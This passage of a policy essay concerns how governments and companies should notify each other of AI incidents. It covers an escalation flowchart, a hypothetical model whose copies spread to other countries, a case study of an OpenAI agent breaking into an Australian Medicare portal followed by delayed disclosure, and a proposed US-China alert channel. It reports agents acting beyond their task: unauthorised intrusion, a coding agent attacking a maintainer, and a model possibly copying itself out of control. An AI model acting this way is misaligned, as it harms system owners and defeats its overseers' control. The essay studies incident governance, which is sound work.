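Officials would find it easier to decide how long to wait if they had agreed on a threshold beforehand. The 2026 proposal by Gomez and colleagues sets out eight criteria as a flowchart, which covers these questions:

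1. Did AI help cause the event?
2. Does an existing rule exclude it, for example because it is military?
3. Does it involve help with weapons of mass destruction, exfiltrated weights or a developer's loss of control?
4. Does it share a cause with earlier incidents?
5. What kind of harm has it done, and how severe is it?
6. Does containment require international coordination?
7. Has it done irreversible damage in one country that affects others?
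8. Was it a near miss that revealed a flaw other countries may share?

Depending on the answers, officials discard the incident, send an alert that shares information or offers support, or escalate the incident to international coordination. If the answer to the third question is yes, they escalate at once, before anyone has confirmed harm. Gomez and colleagues think this is justified when there is little time to intervene, severe and irreversible harm is likely without action, and nobody can see both the danger and the damage it does. A's case clearly meets the last condition, because only the developer knows what it has lost and only people in B, C and D can see what the copies are doing.

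Gomez and colleagues left out intent on purpose. Officials can rarely determine it in the first assessment, and states must report dangerous diseases to the World Health Organization whether an outbreak is natural or deliberate. A can follow the same principle by warning the host states before it knows whether the weights were stolen.

They tested the criteria on ten incidents, asking which question would have triggered a response to each and what evidence was available at the time. Under the criteria, five incidents would have led to escalation, including an espionage campaign in which state-sponsored hackers used Claude Code. Two would have led to an alert, one of them involving a coding agent that publicly attacked a software maintainer who had rejected its work. The other three would have led to no international response.

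One of those three was an alleged plot in India to use the poison ricin, and nobody had confirmed that AI played a part. A might face the same difficulty on the first morning if it had only a report of strange traffic. The framework lets assessors state how confident they are about AI's role, which should keep some uncertain cases from being left out.

None of the ten incidents involved a model spreading through other people's computers. The test is therefore little evidence of how officials would apply the third question to A, where they could still argue over whether the developer had lost control. Gomez and colleagues also acknowledge that assessors might disagree about the same incident.

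### The Medicare breach

In 2026 OpenAI waited for better facts before it told Australia about a breach. Information Age's *Inside OpenAI's Medicare breach* (2026) gives a timeline of much of what followed, based on almost 100 pages of emails and text messages that Katy Gallagher, Australia's minister for government services, tabled in parliament on 23 November.

OpenAI had asked an internal agent, which lacked the usual safeguards of its public models, to research medical spending. The agent first tried and failed to get non-public data from the Australian Institute of Health and Welfare. It then broke into Medicare's statistics portal between 4 and 5 a.m. on 19 June, Australian time, and retrieved both public and non-public data. Some reports give the date as 18 June, which it still was in the United States.

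Nobody in Australia noticed when an OpenAI agent breached a Medicare web portal. According to Information Age's *OpenAI agent hacks Medicare web portal*, OpenAI began reviewing its agents' past activity after the Hugging Face intrusion in July. The review covered billions of runs, and by 12 August the security team had recorded the Medicare breach internally.

OpenAI emailed Services Australia, the agency that runs Medicare, at 2.42 a.m. on 10 September. It used an address for security tip-offs from the public, and staff first saw the message almost 36 hours later, during a daily check of the inbox. After the weekend they began to test whether the reported flaw was real, and the agency's chief information security officer told other technology executives about "a potential vulnerability". Staff confirmed the flaw on 15 September.

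| Date in 2026 | Event | Days since the breach |
|---|---|---|
| 19 June | The agent enters the portal | 0 |
| 12 August | OpenAI has recorded the breach by this date | 54 |
| 10 September | OpenAI emails Services Australia | 83 |
| 11 September | Staff find the email | 84 |
| 15 September | Staff confirm the flaw | 88 |
| 19 September | The Prime Minister's office has been told | 92 |
| 24 September | The Prime Minister announces the breach | 97 |

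The news reached the Prime Minister's office, the national cyber security coordinator and Australia's AI Safety Institute nine days after it arrived in the inbox. Head Topics' *Australia to impose criminal penalties on AI companies after Medicare data hack* adds that Deputy Prime Minister Richard Marles had met OpenAI chief executive Sam Altman about a week before the email arrived. By mid-September, government staff were worried that OpenAI might announce the breach before they were ready.

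Fortune's *'Expressed my disappointment'* (2026) reports that Prime Minister Anthony Albanese complained about both the delay and how OpenAI had delivered the news. The breach did little damage. The agent had accessed aggregate statistics and internal file names but, as far as OpenAI could tell, no patient records. The government closed the portal and moved its data to a safer system.

The Prime Minister's office found out about the breach after 92 days. OpenAI isn't known to have recorded it for the first 54, so most of the delay wasn't a decision to wait, but the company did decide to wait during the 29 days between the record and the email. ITPro's *Australian prime minister says OpenAI took ‘way too long’* quotes its explanation that it was "validating and investigating the facts". In October OpenAI's Jason Kwon told the parliamentary inquiry much the same, but added that the company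 had learned "it is better to inform even with partial information", Information Age reports. An Anthropic executive said at the same hearing that his company would notify Australia within days.

The extra month allowed OpenAI to write that it had found no evidence of access to patient records, which must have reassured the people who read the email. But Services Australia's staff still had to check the flaw for themselves, and Gallagher said that the government was not confident it knew what the agent had done until a technical briefing on 22 September. What was known kept changing even after the briefing. Albanese initially mentioned three other websites that the agent might have visited, but by October OpenAI had confirmed that its agents had accessed data within at least five government websites.

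OpenAI knew about a hole in a government server for at least 29 days while the server's operator did not. Anyone else who found the hole could have used it. A two-line message in August might have been enough to get the portal closed.

The breach would probably have led to an alert under Gomez and colleagues' criteria, because it did little harm but revealed a flaw that other governments' websites might share.

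### Australia's new rules

On 10 November the Australian government accepted all the recommendations of a rapid review into the breach. According to ČT24's *Austrálie zpřísní dohled nad umělou inteligencí, reaguje na incident spojený s OpenAI*, which cites Reuters, companies will have to report AI safety incidents, a new regulator will be able to impose heavy penalties, and the government wants to bring an AI bill to parliament in 2027. Until then, companies decide for themselves whether to report, as OpenAI and Anthropic acknowledged at the inquiry.

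The commitment may be weaker than it sounds. The recommendation was to "consider" compulsory notification within set times, according to UA.News' *Australia to consider mandatory reporting of AI incidents*, which summarises The Guardian's coverage. Head Topics, a news aggregator, reports that the government has not set a deadline but expects to protect companies from some penalties if they report in time.

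That protection would partly address the problem with late confessions, because a company would know in advance what it could gain by speaking before the deadline. But a company that missed the deadline might again prefer to say nothing. The deadline should probably be counted from when the company first has good reason to suspect an incident, so that it can't gain time by taking longer to confirm one.

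### What a company's delay shows about states

The agent in the Medicare case reached a server but did not spread. OpenAI found no sign that the agent had kept access to the server, and the agent left no running copy for Australia to remove. OpenAI had almost nothing to gain from foreign help, so we can't tell from this case whether a government would warn others sooner if it needed their help.

The case also involves a company, not a state, warning a foreign agency. OpenAI had customers to keep in Australia and might have faced legal action there. A's government would worry less about foreign courts and more about a rival learning of a weakness. It might take longer to decide because more departments would have a say, but it would probably know whom to call.

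Some of what happened could happen to a government too. OpenAI's staff had a good reason to wait each day, and the delay still grew to a month. The company then came forward voluntarily and drew public anger for doing so late. Nobody can separate the anger over the delay from the anger over the breach, but Albanese's complaint suggests that there is a penalty for confessing late, though it may be small, since OpenAI was not expected to face any punishment.

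The nine-day delay inside the Australian government is also a lesson for host states. Even if A acted on the first morning, its message would come too late if it sat in the wrong inbox in C for a week while the copies doubled every day.

### What a first message can say

OpenAI's email, though late, is a useful example of a short warning. It described how the model had made the server carry out instructions without a password, and what the model had read and written there. It also listed the kinds of damage for which OpenAI had found no evidence, and offered a briefing and supporting material. However, OpenAI sent it to an address that nobody was monitoring.

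A would know less on the first morning, but it could still send the host states something like this:

- Computers at these addresses appear to be running an AI model that came from our territory.
- Please keep the files off any connected machine, and don't run them.
- Please don't disconnect anything until we have agreed on a time, unless the system is putting people in danger.
- We did not order this. We don't yet know whether someone stole the model or it copied itself.
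- There may be other copies that we haven't found.
- This official will answer at any hour and will send an update within 12 hours, even if we have learned nothing new.

The sentence about what A does not know protects A's credibility. If A presents something as certain and turns out to be wrong, B will trust the next update less. The promise of an update also makes it harder for A's officials to go back to waiting, because B will notice if nothing arrives.

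A could leave the developer's name out of this message and supply it later. Under the Early Notification Convention, states are likewise expected to give the basic facts of a nuclear accident first and add to them later. The message to D might need to be shorter than the one to B, but A should send every host state the request about timing.

### The channel between Washington and Beijing

The United States and China have begun to set up a way to send each other such messages. Their leaders discussed an official AI dialogue in Beijing in May 2026 but did not formalise it. On 20 September, after talks in New York, US Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent said Washington had proposed a notification system for AI incidents that could threaten national security. The Straits Times' *Despite trust deficit, US and China explore alert system for AI safety* reports that he did not explain how it would work.

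Presidents Trump and Xi agreed to the channel at their summit in Washington that week. *U.S. And China Vow Greater Cooperation On AI* (2026), on ChinaTechNews.com, reproduces both governments' statements. The White House announced a "bilateral communication channel for SI incidents", where SI stands for "super intelligence", Trump's preferred term. The Chinese text has "AI incidents" instead.

The agreement left most of the work for later. 최's *미중, 선전 APEC계기 AI 협력 틀 구축 논의, 기술패권 경쟁 속 실무협의* cites an October South China Morning Post report that officials hoped to have a basic framework ready for the leaders' November meeting in Shenzhen and settle the operating details afterwards. In remarks released on 11 November, Bessent said the channel would provide prompt notice of serious incidents involving each country's models. He gave no start date and did not describe how the two sides would handle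 an alert, according to EconoTimes' *U.S. and China Develop Direct Alert Channel for Superintelligence Incidents* (2026).

Trump and Xi met in Shenzhen on 19 November, but public accounts don't make clear whether the channel exists yet. UDN's *川習三會習近平指中美經貿加強溝通 川普稱雙方對AI監管有共識*, which draws on China's state news agency, reports Xi's call for more communication about AI risks but doesn't mention the channel. KJZZ's *Trump touts meeting with Xi and Putin but offers few results* (2026) notes that Trump announced "joint guardrails" the next day without giving details. Bessent's account of the meeting, reported in AsiaOne, concerns human control of military AI. VOA's *US, China leaders agree on human control of military SI* notes that even this understanding didn't appear in any written statement.

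UDN's *中美人工智慧對話 登場* reported that the US and Chinese governments would hold their next AI dialogue on 27 November. Trump and Xi were due to meet again at the G20 summit in Miami in mid-December.

### What the two governments have not defined

The most obvious gap is what counts as an incident. Berkowitz (2026), in *U.S. and China agree to "super intelligence" dialogue amid AI tensions*, noted in September that it was unclear which incidents would qualify or what each side would tell the other. 張 reports in *APEC｜特朗普：有與習主席討論AI 雙方一致認為設部份限制是好事* that when NBC asked Trump in November what minimum limits on AI he and Xi had in mind, he said they had not discussed definitions.

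Specialists have suggested different thresholds. Paul Triolo told VOA that a likely trigger would be an autonomous agent gaining unauthorised access to websites or other internet resources in either country. Kyle Chan of the Brookings Institution expected the two sides to concentrate on serious physical or economic harm, such as an accidental cyberattack that shuts down a hospital. The Medicare breach would have met Triolo's threshold but not Chan's. The hack of the university in D would also have met only Triolo's, at least until the copies there did serious harm.

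The two governments also have to agree on who applies the threshold. Huxiu's commentary says it is unsettled who would judge whether an incident seriously threatens national security, and that China wants to keep either side from defining this alone. If A alone decides what is serious, it can call an incident minor and stay silent.

Neither government can report what its companies haven't told it. In an AFP report published by Khaleej Times, Chan said Chinese developers are "scared of revealing things that might hurt their reputation". American developers have disclosed more, but Australia's experience shows how long a voluntary report can take. Manoj Harjani, an AI governance researcher in Singapore, told The Straits Times that the proposed alert system lacks private-sector involvement.

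There is also no public rule on how each side would protect what it learns. Triolo thinks whether the channel survives tense periods depends on this. If A sent D a list of compromised machines and read about it in a newspaper the next day, A would probably not send another.

### Whether a channel makes telling cheaper

A working channel could make it easier for a state to warn others. A notice through an established office would look more routine than an urgent call from a rival's president, and a promise of confidentiality would protect some of A's prestige. Sun Chenghao, a researcher at Tsinghua University, told The Straits Times that named contacts, agreed categories of incident and emergency procedures would help to clarify facts and intentions early in a crisis. He thinks the two sides need to recognise that they share some vulnerabilities, but don't need to trust each other first.

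Suppose the channel reduced what A loses by telling from 10 to 7. With the other numbers unchanged, telling would remain the better choice for about 21 days instead of 12. By day 30, A would still be better off hiding, because it would gain 8 by telling but lose 11. The channel would therefore give a hesitant government more time to speak, but would not make telling worthwhile for one that waited too long.

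A channel can't remove all the drawbacks of warning. D would still learn that A's developer had lost control of a valuable model, and a warning about stolen weights could easily turn into an accusation. On 8 September three US agencies accused six Chinese AI companies of copying American models' abilities by training on their output, probably with the Chinese government's knowledge. Beijing called the charge groundless. After that exchange, officials in either capital might expect a report of a theft to start an argument instead of a search for the stolen weights.

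The officials at the other end also have to answer. In 1999, after American aircraft mistakenly bombed the Chinese embassy in Belgrade, US officials could not reach their Chinese counterparts. The two governments could test the new channel by using it for minor incidents, such as an agent that entered a company's website and did no harm. Admitting these would do either government little harm, and the staff on both sides would learn whom to call and how long an answer takes before they had to report a case like A's.
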